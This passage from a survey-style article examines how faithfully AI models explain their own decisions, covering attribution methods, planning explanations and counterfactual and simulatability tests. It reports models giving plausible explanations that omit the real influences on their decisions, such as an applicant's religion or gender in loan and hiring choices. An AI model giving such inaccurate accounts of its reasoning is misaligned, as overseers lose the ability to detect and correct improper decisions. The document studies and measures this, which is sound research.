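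Next, MExGen uses a grammar parser to divide the document into paragraphs, sentences, phrases or words. This avoids fragments such as "waste of good". The simplest way to score a unit is *leave-one-out*, which removes the unit and measures how much *S* falls. This fails when a document repeats itself. If two sentences both give the number of people injured in a crash, removing either one may change nothing, so both get a low score. Two other versions, C-LIME and L-SHAP, reduce the problem by sometimes removing two or three units at once. C-LIME then finds the scores that best predict all the results, while L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over different combinations of missing neighbors.

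MExGen creates its levels by scoring large units of text, splitting only the most important ones into smaller units, and then scoring the mixture of large and small units. It can start with paragraphs, but in the experiments it started with sentences and went down to phrases for summarization and to words for question answering. It split at most three sentences per article for one small summarization model, the top quarter of sentences for larger models, and only the top sentence for question answering.

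Refinement saves a lot of computation because each test requires another run of the language model. For an article of 40 sentences with 20 words each, leave-one-out needs 800 runs to score every word. If it instead scores the 40 sentences first and then splits the top three into their 60 words, the second round scores those words and the other 37 sentences, for a total of 40 + 97 = 137 runs. C-LIME needs about five to ten runs per unit, but its total also grows in proportion to the number of units.

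In one of the researchers' examples, the model summarized a news story about human remains found near a British road. The phrase-level scores indicated that it had copied "further skeletal remains" almost directly and had changed the road name "M54" to "motorway". A sentence-level account would have shown where the summary came from, but not that the model copied one phrase and reworded the other.

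These savings can cause MExGen to miss influential phrases, because it uses the coarse scores to select which units to examine more finely. If two phrases in a sentence push the output in opposite directions, the sentence may score close to zero, and MExGen won't examine its phrases unless users choose the units to refine themselves. CafGa, an interactive tool from 2025, also lets users choose how to segment the text.

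To evaluate MExGen, Monteiro Paes and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring parts of each document, up to a fifth of the text, and measured how much the output changed as they went. A larger total change meant the method had better identified the parts that mattered. In seven of the eight combinations of model and dataset they tested, all three versions of MExGen beat PartitionSHAP, an older method that they allowed at least as many runs. The largest gap was for Llama 3 answering questions about short passages, where MExGen's L-SHAP version scored 57.0 and PartitionSHAP scored 38.5. In the eighth, PartitionSHAP was slightly ahead, with 33.2 against 32.1.

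They also compared MExGen with the models' own explanations. After a model summarized an article, they gave it its summary and the article, with every unit numbered, and asked it to list the units that had mattered most. They then ran the same deletion test on its list.

| Model | Articles | Measure of change | MExGen (C-LIME) | Model's own list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.3 | XSUM | Probability | 18.9 | 9.5 |
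| Granite 3.3 | XSUM | Text only | 15.4 | 12.4 |
| Granite 3.3 | CNN/Daily Mail | Probability | 17.3 | 7.1 |
| Granite 3.3 | CNN/Daily Mail | Text only | 11.9 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | XSUM | Text only | 12.7 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | CNN/Daily Mail | Text only | 14.1 | 13.5 |

C-LIME won every comparison, though only narrowly in the last row, where leave-one-out tied with DeepSeek-V3's list. The test somewhat favored MExGen, which chooses units by deleting text and measuring the change. That is almost exactly what the test measures, and the models had to answer without trying any deletions. The result still shows that the models' lists missed passages whose removal would have changed the summary more. But both models date from 2024 or 2025, and a ranked list of numbers is a very limited self-explanation.

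The researchers asked for these lists at two levels, once for sentences alone and once for the mixture of sentences and phrases. This comes close to asking a model to explain one decision coarsely and then finely. But they scored each list by deletion and did not report whether the two lists agreed.

People's impressions of the explanations did not always match the automated results. The researchers surveyed 88 machine learning practitioners at a technology company, showing them articles with the important parts highlighted. When asked which explanation better captured how the model had produced its summary, 57% chose scores based on text similarity and 35% chose scores based on the model's probabilities. The probability-based scores had done better in the automated tests because they held up best when the researchers changed the measure used in the deletion test. Monteiro Paes and colleagues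 acknowledge that such a survey does not necessarily measure faithfulness. On the level of detail, about 56% of participants preferred the mixture of sentences and phrases and 44% preferred sentences alone, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Putting the scores into words

MExGen produces highlights, but most readers want explanations in sentences. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested the effect of turning MExGen's results into prose. They had three small language models answer questions about Wikipedia passages, and used MExGen to find the sentence and the word that most influenced each answer. To measure simulatability, they then had GPT-5-mini predict each model's answer to a second question about the same passage, with and without an explanation of that model's first answer. The figures below are the average improvements in exactly correct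 predictions across the three models.

| Explanation of the first answer | Improvement in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Fixed template quoting the top sentence | 13.8 |
| Fixed template quoting the top sentence and its top word | 8.6 |
| Fixed template quoting the top word | −0.3 |
| MExGen's result, rewritten fluently by a language model | 2.1 |
| Model's own explanation, written after the answer | 3.5 |
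| Model's chain of thought | 21.5 |

The coarse account, a single sentence, was far more useful than the fine one, a single word. Giving both helped less than giving the sentence alone. Quoting the top three sentences raised the improvement to 16.9 points, so extra detail is not harmful in itself. The single word, out of context, seems to have distracted the predictor.

Rewriting the explanations in fluent prose removed most of the benefit, even though Hong and Roth told the rewriting model to add nothing to MExGen's results. This result and the faulty patient texts that Musicco and colleagues found show that a language model can make a carefully computed explanation worse when putting it into prose.

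These gains measure usefulness for prediction, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. When Hong and Roth used Llama 3's chain of thought to predict the answers of the other two models, it still improved predictions by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama 3 itself. More of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage than from information about Llama 3. The advantage of the template explanations did not carry over reliably to a second experiment, which trained a smaller model to imitate the answers. It is also unclear whether people would benefit in the same way as GPT-5-mini.

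### Removing facts from a plan

Automated planning offers a stricter way to build levels. A planning program works from a list of facts that can be true or false, a starting situation, a goal, and a set of actions, each with conditions that must hold before it and effects that hold afterwards. In *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) simplify this description by deleting one fact at a time, wherever it appears. The resulting descriptions form a *lattice*, a network with the full description at the bottom and the barest at the top. Each step up removes one fact, and many routes lead to the top because the facts can be removed in any order.

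The main example is a Mars rover that has to sample a rock. Sampling requires a battery level above 75%, and the rover can recharge only at its lander, so it plans to go there first. A human operator who doesn't know the battery rules asks why the rover doesn't drive straight to the rock, since the direct route would work in the operator's simplified picture.

Deleting a fact from a description removes some of the conditions that a plan's actions depend on and adds none. A plan that works in the full description therefore still works in the simpler one, so a plan that fails in the simpler description must also fail in the full one. A plan that works in the simpler description may still fail in the full one, because the deletion may have removed a condition that the plan doesn't meet.

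This guarantees that a short explanation of failure stays true as more detail is added. Once the operator learns that sampling needs a battery level above 75%, the direct route fails in the operator's picture, and further detail about the rover cannot change that. Explanations of success have no such guarantee. The direct route worked in the operator's picture until the battery was included, so a short account of why a plan will work may be wrong because of something it leaves out. This makes the lattice weaker than causal abstraction, whose guarantee covers both success and failure.

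The rover does not know exactly which facts the operator is missing, so the program finds a sufficient explanation as follows.

1. It finds every description in the lattice in which the operator's alternative plan would succeed. The operator's own picture must be one of these, because the operator expects the plan to work.
2. It keeps only the most abstract of them.
3. It searches for the cheapest set of facts that makes the plan fail in all of these. The cost is the number of changes the listener has to make to their picture of the task.
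4. Since failure carries over to more detailed descriptions, the same facts also make the plan fail in the operator's picture, whichever one that is.

In the example, the 75% threshold is enough. The program does not need to mention the other battery thresholds or the rover's storage space.

Finding the explanation that requires the fewest changes can take a long time, so Sreedharan and colleagues also tried a faster method, which repeatedly adds the fact that refutes the most remaining alternatives per change required. On a set of rover problems with four alternative plans to refute, the smallest explanations required about 11 changes on average, compared with about 193 for explaining every missing fact. The exact search took 204 seconds, while the faster method took 49 seconds and produced explanations that required only about 5% more changes.

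They also tried the approach on a real robot that was putting away groceries and needed a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. A novice who asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself learns that it can't reach the shelf. An expert who suggests a particular grip learns that gripping the jar that low would make the arm collide with the table. The two answers are consistent because the researchers defined the coarse concept "reachable" from finer ones about grips and collision-free movements. This is one of the clearest cases of a single decision explained at two levels of abstraction, although the novice and the expert asked slightly different questions.

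*Why Couldn't You do that?* (Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2019) presents a method for explaining why no plan can achieve a goal. The method searches for the most abstract description in which the task is still impossible, and then for the first essential step that cannot happen there. If four friends want to share a taxi, the explanation might be that new city rules forbid taxis to carry more than two passengers. In an online study with 39 valid responses, about 95% of participants preferred an explanation based on the blocked step to a list of three plans and how each one fails. In a second study with 60 valid responses, 44% wanted the blocked step together with one example of a failed plan. Both studies asked which explanation participants preferred and did not test what they had understood.

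### Reading an agent's log upward

A third kind of source is a record of what a program did. Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-level Explainability Framework for Engineering and Understanding BDI Agents*, work with agents that store their beliefs, goals and intentions as explicit data. Their framework turns the agent's log into accounts at three levels:

- The **implementation level** describes events in the programming language, such as the selection of a plan or the suspension of a goal, for the developers who debug the agent.
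- The **design level** translates these events into beliefs, goals and intentions, for the people who designed the system.
- The **domain level** would describe the agent's behavior in terms of the task, for its users.

Rules map the events at each level to events at the next. Each level also has its own rule for what counts as a reason. At the implementation level, the reason for an event is the nearest goal linked to the same intention. At the design level, the reason for an action is the intention behind it, and the reason for that intention is a goal. If a delivery agent drives to a charging point, the implementation-level explanation might give only the goal of recharging, while the design-level explanation would give the intention to drive there and then the goal. Both explanations come from the same log and give compatible reasons.

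Yan and colleagues have built a prototype for the first two levels and leave the domain level for future work. Most users would want the domain level, but it is also the hardest, because the log does not record what the task means to people. Someone has to supply that knowledge, for example by writing out in advance how the system should behave in each situation.

They suggest that the framework could also apply to agents based on language models. The log of such an agent would record its messages and the tools it used, but not the beliefs and intentions behind them. The framework would have to infer those or rely on the model's self-explanation.

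### What a shared source cannot supply

When explanations at every level come from one source, they all inherit its errors. The planning guarantee, for example, holds only relative to the robot's description of the world. If the rover's battery rule is wrong, the short and long explanations will both repeat the error. Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) also assume that the listener's understanding of the world is incomplete but contains nothing false, which is often untrue of people.

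MExGen's source is even less certain, because its scores depend on how it measures a change in the output. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues scored the same news articles with different measures, the rankings based on the model's probabilities had a correlation of only 0.43 to 0.58 with the rankings based on text (1 would mean identical rankings). Each ranking may fairly reflect its own measure, but a user who sees only the highlights won't know which measure was used. But outsiders can run MExGen without the model developer's help, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend as a safeguard against developers who might tune explanations to hide undesirable behavior.

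The larger gap is that ACD, HEDGE and MExGen can vary the length of the input pieces an explanation points to, but not how abstract its concepts are. Given the heart patient's record, MExGen might highlight the sentence about the exercise test and then the words "flat ST segment". It could not produce "signs of poor blood supply during exercise" unless the record contained that phrase. It also could not report a reason that is absent from the input, such as something the model learned in training.

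Planning lattices contain coarse concepts only because engineers defined the facts and the ways to combine them. Engineers can do this for a robot with a fixed set of actions, but nobody has done it for a language model that may judge a medical record in one conversation and a loan application in the next. A coarse account of the model's reasons therefore has to come from a person's interpretation or from the model itself.

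## Whether short and long self-explanations name what mattered

When a model explains its own decision, researchers have no list of its real reasons to compare the explanation with, so they supply a reason themselves. They insert a word into a question, then check whether the model's answer changes and whether its new explanation mentions the word. Siegel and colleagues (2025) did this while asking for explanations of different lengths, so their study is the most direct test of whether the level of detail affects faithfulness.

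### Inserting a reason

Two of their examples come from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. The model reads a text and a hypothesis, then judges whether the hypothesis is definitely true, definitely false or neither.

In one text, a teacher in a museum warns her students about their behavior and asks them to be quiet. The hypothesis is that she wants her class to enjoy a field trip. The model answered "neither" with a probability of 100%. Siegel and colleagues then changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy" and ran the model again from the start. This time it answered "definitely false" with a probability of 97%, and explained that asking for quiet contradicts the idea of the students "exultantly enjoying the field trip." This explanation passes because it mentions the word that changed the answer.

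In the other text, an older man sweeps the ground while someone else enters a building. The hypothesis is that the man is outdoors. The model first answered "neither", explaining that he might be sweeping inside a building. When "building" was changed to "greyish building", the model answered "definitely true" with a probability of 94%, because sweeping the ground "implies he is outdoors." This explanation fails because it doesn't mention the building's color and relies on a fact that the model had treated as inconclusive before the change. It sounds reasonable, so a reader who saw only the second answer would have no reason to doubt it.

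### Why repeating the question defeats the original test

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) introduced this procedure as the *counterfactual test* in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*. They trained small models to give answers and explain them, and a separate program to find insertions that would change the answers. In one example, the text described a man in a black suit, and the model changed its answer when "a tall person in a suit" became "a tall person in a blue suit". Its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", did not mention the added word. Depending on the model, the dataset and the way of choosing words, between 41% and 88% of explanations failed to mention a word that had changed the answer. Atanasova and colleagues warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness, since the test covers only reasons that researchers have added.

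The researchers also turned explanations back into questions. One model explained that people who are talking are not necessarily having a chat. But when given the text "People are talking" and the hypothesis "They are having a chat", it answered that the hypothesis was definitely true because the two sentences mean the same thing. On a common-sense dataset, up to 40% of explanations failed this second test.

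The counterfactual test has a serious loophole, because an explanation that repeats the whole question always passes. Siegel and colleagues (2025) prove this with the extreme case of a model that answers at random and copies out the question as its explanation. The model gets a perfect score, even though its explanations contain no information about what influenced its answers.

Real models show a similar pattern. Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 on three datasets. In e-SNLI, the model judges pairs of sentences like those above; in ECQA, it answers common-sense questions with five options; and in ComVE, it decides which of two sentences violates common sense. These are the results for the largest version (70 billion parameters) when it answered before explaining.

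| Dataset | Influential words the explanations omitted | Correlation between influence and mention |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29% | 0.41 |
| ECQA | 24% | 0.08 |
| ComVE | 70% | 0.17 |

The ECQA explanations are the most faithful by the counterfactual test because they omit the fewest influential words. But they are wordy and repeat much of the question, so they mention uninfluential words almost as often as influential ones. A word's appearance in one of these explanations is therefore very weak evidence that it mattered.

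The last column gives the results of the *correlational counterfactual test*, which Siegel and colleagues introduced in 2024 to close the loophole. It measures an insertion's influence as half the sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible answers. In the greyish example, "definitely true" rose by 93.6 points and "neither" fell by 93.7, so the influence is about 0.94. The score is the correlation, over many insertions, between influence and whether the explanation mentions the insertion. Explanations score high only if they mention influential words and leave out the others, so copying the question does not raise the score.

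The 2025 study also uses a simpler version that records only whether the top answer changed, so it works for models that return only text. This version accounts for 92% of the variation in the original correlational scores, compared with 9% for the counterfactual test.

### Five instructions about length

Siegel and colleagues (2025) tested 75 models from 13 families on the same three datasets, with 20,000 insertions of random adjectives and adverbs for each. Because random words often produce nonsense, they had a language model rate how natural each altered sentence was and kept only the top 5%. They also used each model's most likely output every time, so that answers would not change by chance.

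Of the 75 models, 34 were *pretrained* models, which only continue a text, and 41 were *instruction-tuned* models, which developers trained further to follow requests. Only instruction-tuned models can respond to a request for more or less detail. Siegel and colleagues asked these models for "very concise", "concise", "comprehensive" or "very comprehensive" explanations, and also ran them with no instruction about length. They repeated each condition with the explanation before and after the answer, and with and without human-written example explanations. The newest models date from early 2025.

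They treat an explanation as a kind of detector that picks out influential words by mentioning them. It can then be wrong in two ways, by missing a word that mattered or by mentioning one that did not. Two rates describe its performance:

- The **true positive rate** is the share of influential insertions that the explanations mention. This is also the score on the counterfactual test.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of uninfluential insertions that they mention.

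A longer explanation will usually raise both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, since it has room for more words that mattered and more that didn't. It is better only if the true positive rate rises enough to justify the extra false positives.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a model's concise explanations mention 40% of the influential words and 10% of the others, while its comprehensive explanations mention 80% and 50%. In both cases, the true positive rate is 30 percentage points higher than the false positive rate.

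If *T* is the true positive rate, *F* is the false positive rate and *k* is the number of influential insertions for each uninfluential one, the simpler correlational score is

> √*k* × (*T* − *F*) / √[(*Tk* + *F*) × ((1 − *T*)*k* + 1 − *F*)].

The score therefore depends on *k*, which is a property of the words that the researchers inserted, as well as on the explanations.

| Mix of inserted words | Concise | Comprehensive |
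|---|---|---|
| 1 influential for every 100 others | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Equal numbers | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| 10 influential for every 1 other | 0.18 | 0.21 |

The explanations separate the two kinds of word equally well in every row, but their scores change with the proportion of influential words, and the comprehensive ones score higher in the last row. The scores change because false positives dominate the correlation when influential words are rare. For example, out of 10 influential words and 1,000 others, the concise explanations mention 4 and 100, while the comprehensive ones mention 8 and 500. The comprehensive explanations find four more words that mattered, but they also include 400 more that did not.

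Real tests are close to the first row. On ComVE, only 1.4% of the insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's answer. That model's concise explanations scored higher than its comprehensive ones on both versions of the correlational test, and the imbalance had its strongest effect on ComVE. But the score favors brevity whenever most of the inserted words are irrelevant, so these results don't establish that short explanations are more faithful. With different inserted words, the same explanations could have ranked the other way.

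The preference is not entirely artificial, because medical records and loan applications also contain many details that make no difference, and an explanation that lists half of them is hard to use. The concise explanations in the example may well be better for a reader with little time, but they miss six of every ten factors that mattered. An auditor looking for one improper influence would probably prefer the long list.

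Siegel and colleagues instead propose *F-AUROC*, which does not depend on the mix. Each length setting is a point on a graph of true positive rate against false positive rate. Two more points represent trivial strategies, (0, 0) for mentioning nothing and (1, 1) for repeating everything. F-AUROC is the area under the outermost line joining the points. A model whose mentions are unrelated to influence scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

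In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.4) and (0.5, 0.8) to (1, 1). The areas under its three segments are 0.02, 0.24 and 0.45, so F-AUROC is 0.71. If the model ignored instructions about length and always gave concise explanations, or always gave comprehensive ones, F-AUROC would be 0.65. A model therefore scores higher if it can give useful explanations at more than one level of detail.

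### What length changed

Larger models had higher F-AUROC scores than smaller ones from the same family. Scores on every measure also rose with task accuracy, and F-AUROC followed accuracy most closely. At a given false-positive rate, the larger models mentioned more of the words that mattered, so their explanations were better at each length.

Instruction tuning let users move a model between short explanations with few mentions and long ones with many, but it did not clearly improve the trade-off between the two rates. Tuned and pretrained models of the same size often lay at different points on roughly the same curve.

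Explanation length also accounts for apparent differences in faithfulness between tuned and pretrained models. On the simpler correlational score, tuned models did better on ECQA and pretrained models did better on e-SNLI. On both datasets, the models that wrote shorter explanations scored higher. Pretrained models imitate the human explanations in their prompts, which are longer than the ones tuned models write on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI.

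Other evidence on model size is less consistent. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own answer would change. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size, and this was not mainly because larger models wrote longer or broader explanations. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help others predict a model's answers, but found that the link with size breaks down above a modest level of capability.

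Siegel and colleagues' results suggest that a model asked for a longer explanation will usually name more of what mattered, but also more of what didn't. The results do not show whether a model's short and long explanations of one decision agree, because each rate is an average over thousands of insertions. In the worked example, the eight influential words in the long explanations might include all four from the short ones, or only two. The length instruction is also in the prompt from the beginning, so the model answers the question again for each length and may reach a different answer.

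### When a mention is not an explanation

The test checks whether a word appears, not what the explanation says about it. In the heart disease example, the faithful feature-by-feature account states that normal blood sugar had no effect. A mention test would count this as a false positive, although the statement is true and useful. It would also give full credit to an explanation that named an influential factor but got the direction of its effect wrong. An explanation that described the building's color without the word "greyish" would fail. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions more intelligently, but early results suggested this would introduce new errors.

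Inserting one word at a time also misses reasons that duplicate each other. If a loan applicant already has one debt large enough to rule out approval, adding another won't change the answer, even if the model gives weight to both. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word may change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to something else in the text. They still expect a faithful explanation to mention the word, because inserting it changed the answer.

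A more fundamental limit is that these tasks test common sense, so a competent model has no incentive to conceal its reasoning. Developers train models to give explanations that people find convincing. If a model solves a problem the way a person would, a convincing explanation will also be faithful, even if the model cannot report on its own reasoning. Siegel and colleagues warn that results from such tasks could overestimate faithfulness in the cases that matter most to overseers, where people would disapprove of the real reason.

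Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested decisions of this kind in *Biases in the Blind Spot*. Seven models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students, and wrote out their reasoning. Another language model suggested attributes that might influence the decisions and produced pairs of applications that differed in one attribute. The researchers flagged an attribute if it shifted the decisions by a statistically significant amount and the models cited it in their reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decisions differed. Merely repeating the attribute did not count as citing it, which avoids part of the problem with mention tests.

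In one pair of loan applications, a single sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The model never cited religion, but it called the same debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable concern in one case and outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. Across 2,500 applications, it approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. In hiring, five of the seven models favored women without citing gender.

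Grok 4.1 Fast discussed demographic details far more than the other models, sometimes only to call them irrelevant. The researchers' automated judge sometimes counted such remarks as citing the attribute, so it may have missed some influences on Grok's decisions.

Arcuschin and colleagues did not ask for explanations of different lengths, so their results can't show whether a longer explanation would have mentioned these influences. There is some reason to doubt it, because QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had the same number of unmentioned influences on its loan decisions as a related model without that training.

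### Training models to mention what mattered

Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that any prompt will make self-explanations reliable. They argue that a model produces its explanation by the same process as its answer, without access to information about that process, so genuine introspection is unlikely. They also consider existing tests of faithfulness unsuitable for self-explanations.

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, tested whether training could make models' self-explanations more faithful. They used two small models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, each with 8 billion parameters. They inserted either random words or hints such as "My teacher believes the answer is A."

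First, they trained the models to say whether an insertion had changed their answer. The correlation between what the models said and what had happened rose from roughly zero to between 0.54 and 0.66. This suggests that models can learn something about what influences their answers, though they may partly have learned which kinds of insertion usually have an effect. But the ability did not carry over to their explanations, where they often wrote that the inserted word had not affected the decision even when it had.

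Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many outputs and receives a reward for the good ones. They rewarded an explanation if it mentioned an influential insertion or left out an uninfluential one. The correlation between influence and mention reached between 0.40 and 0.66 on test questions. They had to balance the data so that half of the insertions were influential, because with one influential insertion for every hundred others, a model could earn almost the full reward by never mentioning any.

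The training also made the explanations shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion. Cheah and colleagues note that this makes disclosure more precise but may remove context that people need to oversee the model. Such training could therefore improve a model's short explanations while making its long ones less useful, though the study did not test this.

Some of the improvement may come from the models' answers drifting toward outdated labels rather than from better explanations. The researchers labeled which insertions were influential before training began and did not update the labels as the models changed. What the models learned also transferred poorly between kinds of insertion. Training Llama on random words raised its score for hints only to 0.18, and Qwen3 showed no such transfer.

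*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) found better transfer between forms of explanation. Training models to explain by naming important words also improved their explanations when they blanked out those words or rewrote the input so that the answer changes. This gives some hope that training at one level of detail could improve explanations at others, but the three forms differ in kind, not just in length.

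### Explanations for different readers

People often ask for a simpler explanation by naming a reader instead of a length. In *Free-text Rationale Generation under Readability Level Control*, Hsu, Feldhus and Hakimov (2024) had four open models judge health claims, offensive posts and pairs of sentences. They told the models to explain each judgment in three sentences, for a college, high school, middle school or sixth-grade student. Because the requested length stayed the same, the study separates the reader's level from the amount of text.

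The instruction changed the writing, but by less than requested. Scores from standard readability formulas moved in the right direction but stayed within a narrow range around high school level. Five people with training in computational linguistics or machine learning tried to identify the intended readers of 200 explanations. They were right 23.7% of the time, no better than guessing among four options.

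Hsu and colleagues report that the models' decisions stayed consistent across intended readers. Accuracy was mostly stable, but on one dataset of abusive posts, Llama 3 was right 60.6% of the time when explaining to college students and 55.6% when explaining to sixth graders. Some of its decisions must have changed with the intended reader, unless the difference came from answers that the researchers discarded for formatting errors.

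The study measured readability, similarity to reference explanations, errors found by other language models, and people's ratings of coherence and informativeness. None of these is a measure of faithfulness. After reading the explanations, the five readers agreed with the models' decisions about hateful posts 78% of the time, although the models were right only about half the time on that dataset. The explanations may have swayed them, but people also often disagree about what counts as hate speech.

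A more recent study, *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026), does measure faithfulness while adapting explanations to the reader, but it varies the reader's language rather than their expertise. The researchers gave two models questions in Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali, and asked for explanations either in the same language or in English. Companies often need explanations in English because their analysts do not read the customer's language. The model also copied out, in the original language, the parts of the input it identified as the basis for its answer, so that the researchers could hide those parts and see whether the answer changed.

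For Hindi versions of the e-SNLI questions, hiding the evidence given with a Hindi explanation changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer 72% of the time, compared with 46% for an English explanation. The model's accuracy was almost identical in the two conditions. For Bengali, the evidence given with English explanations overlapped more with the evidence people had chosen (0.51 compared with 0.38). Asking for an explanation in English could therefore make the evidence look better to people while making it matter less to the model's answer. However, English explanations made Qwen's evidence worse on both measures for Chinese questions, and tended to do the same for hate speech decisions.

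Banerjee and colleagues give an example that involves both abstraction and language. A bank customer writes in Hindi that money has left their account but has not arrived. The correct English summary is that staff should check for a pending transfer or a reversal, but the model sometimes wrote only that the transaction had failed. This summary is shorter and coarser, but also wrong, because it describes a payment that left the account as one that never went through. The researchers recommend checking explanations in the language of the input and treating English versions as summaries for communication, not as records of how the model decided.

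## How accurate and how precise self-explanations are

Tests that insert a word can't show whether someone who reads the whole explanation would understand how the model decides. Mayne and colleagues (2026) measured this through simulatability, which is how well an explanation helps a reader predict the model's decisions. Researchers later asked models for more exact claims, which were much less reliable.

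### Predicting a model from its explanation

In the experiment, a model reads a record, gives one of two answers and explains it. A second model, the predictor, then guesses the first model's answer for a slightly different record. It guesses once after seeing only the original answer, and once after also reading the explanation.

A predictor that is already right 95% of the time has little room to improve, so Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the room available. They call the result *normalized simulatability gain* (NSG):

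> NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For GPT-5.2, the predictors were right 72.50% of the time without explanations and 82.05% with them. They improved by 9.55 points out of a possible 27.50, so NSG is 34.7%, which means the explanations removed about a third of the predictors' errors. An NSG of 100% would mean perfect prediction, and a negative NSG would mean the explanations made predictions worse.

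The study tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, and averaged the results over five predictors. The 7,000 question pairs came from seven datasets: heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, income, staff turnover, bank marketing, and moral dilemmas for self-driving cars. Except in the dilemmas, both records in a pair came from the original dataset and differed in at most two features. Artificial edits can produce impossible records, such as a woman in her thirties who reached menopause at 40 or later.

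Every model's explanations helped overall, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Averages varied more across datasets, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4% on the dilemmas, meaning its explanations made it considerably harder to predict. In a smaller test with questions about social stereotypes, two models also scored low, at 9.4% and 2.9%. Explanations therefore helped least on moral dilemmas and social stereotypes, where an overseer might most want to know the real reason for a decision.

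The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. The two predictors that were most accurate without explanations gained only about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 to 12. Without explanations, the predictors expected a different answer too often, predicting a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the model's answer stayed the same. Explanations reduced this to 12% to 20%.

Predictors may also ignore explanations. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict the outputs of small text classifiers. On several datasets, the predictors were right more than 70% of the time after seeing only a task description and the category names. The classifier had got half the test cases wrong, so giving the correct category every time would have scored 50%. Adding explanations changed few predictions. NSG subtracts whatever a predictor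 can guess without the explanation, so these guesses shouldn't inflate the scores. But a low score could mean that the predictor made poor use of a good explanation.

### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and in 6% to 9% for the leading commercial models. This definition doesn't require the predictors to have been right before reading the explanation, so the figures probably include some cases that were already hard to predict.

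In one example, a self-driving car's brakes have failed. If the car continues ahead, it will hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerves, it will kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that "maintaining the current trajectory" is generally preferable to swerving into a crossing, and that pedestrians deserve special protection. The researchers then swapped the genders, putting the women in the car and the men on the crossing. Neither stated reason depends on gender, but GPT-5.2 now chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 also cited a principle of inaction and then abandoned it after the same swap.

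Both choices killed the men and spared the women, so "spare the women" predicts the two answers better than the principle does. Each model answered each version only once, and chance could explain one of the switches. Even so, the case shows how a general reason can fail. The principle is coarse, sounds respectable and fits the first decision, so a reader could discover the problem only by testing the principle on another case.

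A long explanation can fail in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000. Its explanation of over 200 words discussed her occupation, hours, age, education and the gender pay gap, but not her race or marital status. When the record described a Black, divorced woman instead, the model predicted that she did not earn that much. The test can't show which of the two changes made the difference.

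Across the income dataset, however, changing race, sex or age did not make misleading explanations more common, while changing education level made them about 1.6 times as common. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly struggle to describe how they use complicated, relevant information, and that concealing bias is a smaller part of the problem. Unmentioned biases can still occur, as in Arcuschin and colleagues' hiring and loan decisions, and might affect too few decisions to show up in these averages.

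### The advantage of explaining oneself

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even one unrelated to the model's actual reasons. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The table shows NSG for the three best models in each family.

| Model family | Own explanation | Explanation from another family | Difference in points |
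|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 |

In one pair, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a woman would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized that she had been there for two years at most, while Claude's emphasized low pay in an entry-level job for someone of her age and education. When the record gave her a postgraduate degree and three to five years at the company, GPT-5.2 predicted she would stay, while Claude still predicted she would leave. All five predictors got both answers right when they were given each model's own explanation, and both wrong when the explanations were swapped.

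The difference is statistically significant in every family, but the other model's explanation still provides roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of what a predictor learns is not specific to the model it is predicting. The substitute explanations also came from models explaining their own decisions, not from observers explaining another model's. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that an observer who had studied a model's past answers could match or beat its self-explanations.

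Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence of *privileged access*, meaning that a model can use information about itself that outsiders lack. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the human example of hunger, which people know about without observing their own behavior. Some of the models could also have used their private reasoning text, but the Gemma models do not write any and still showed a small advantage.

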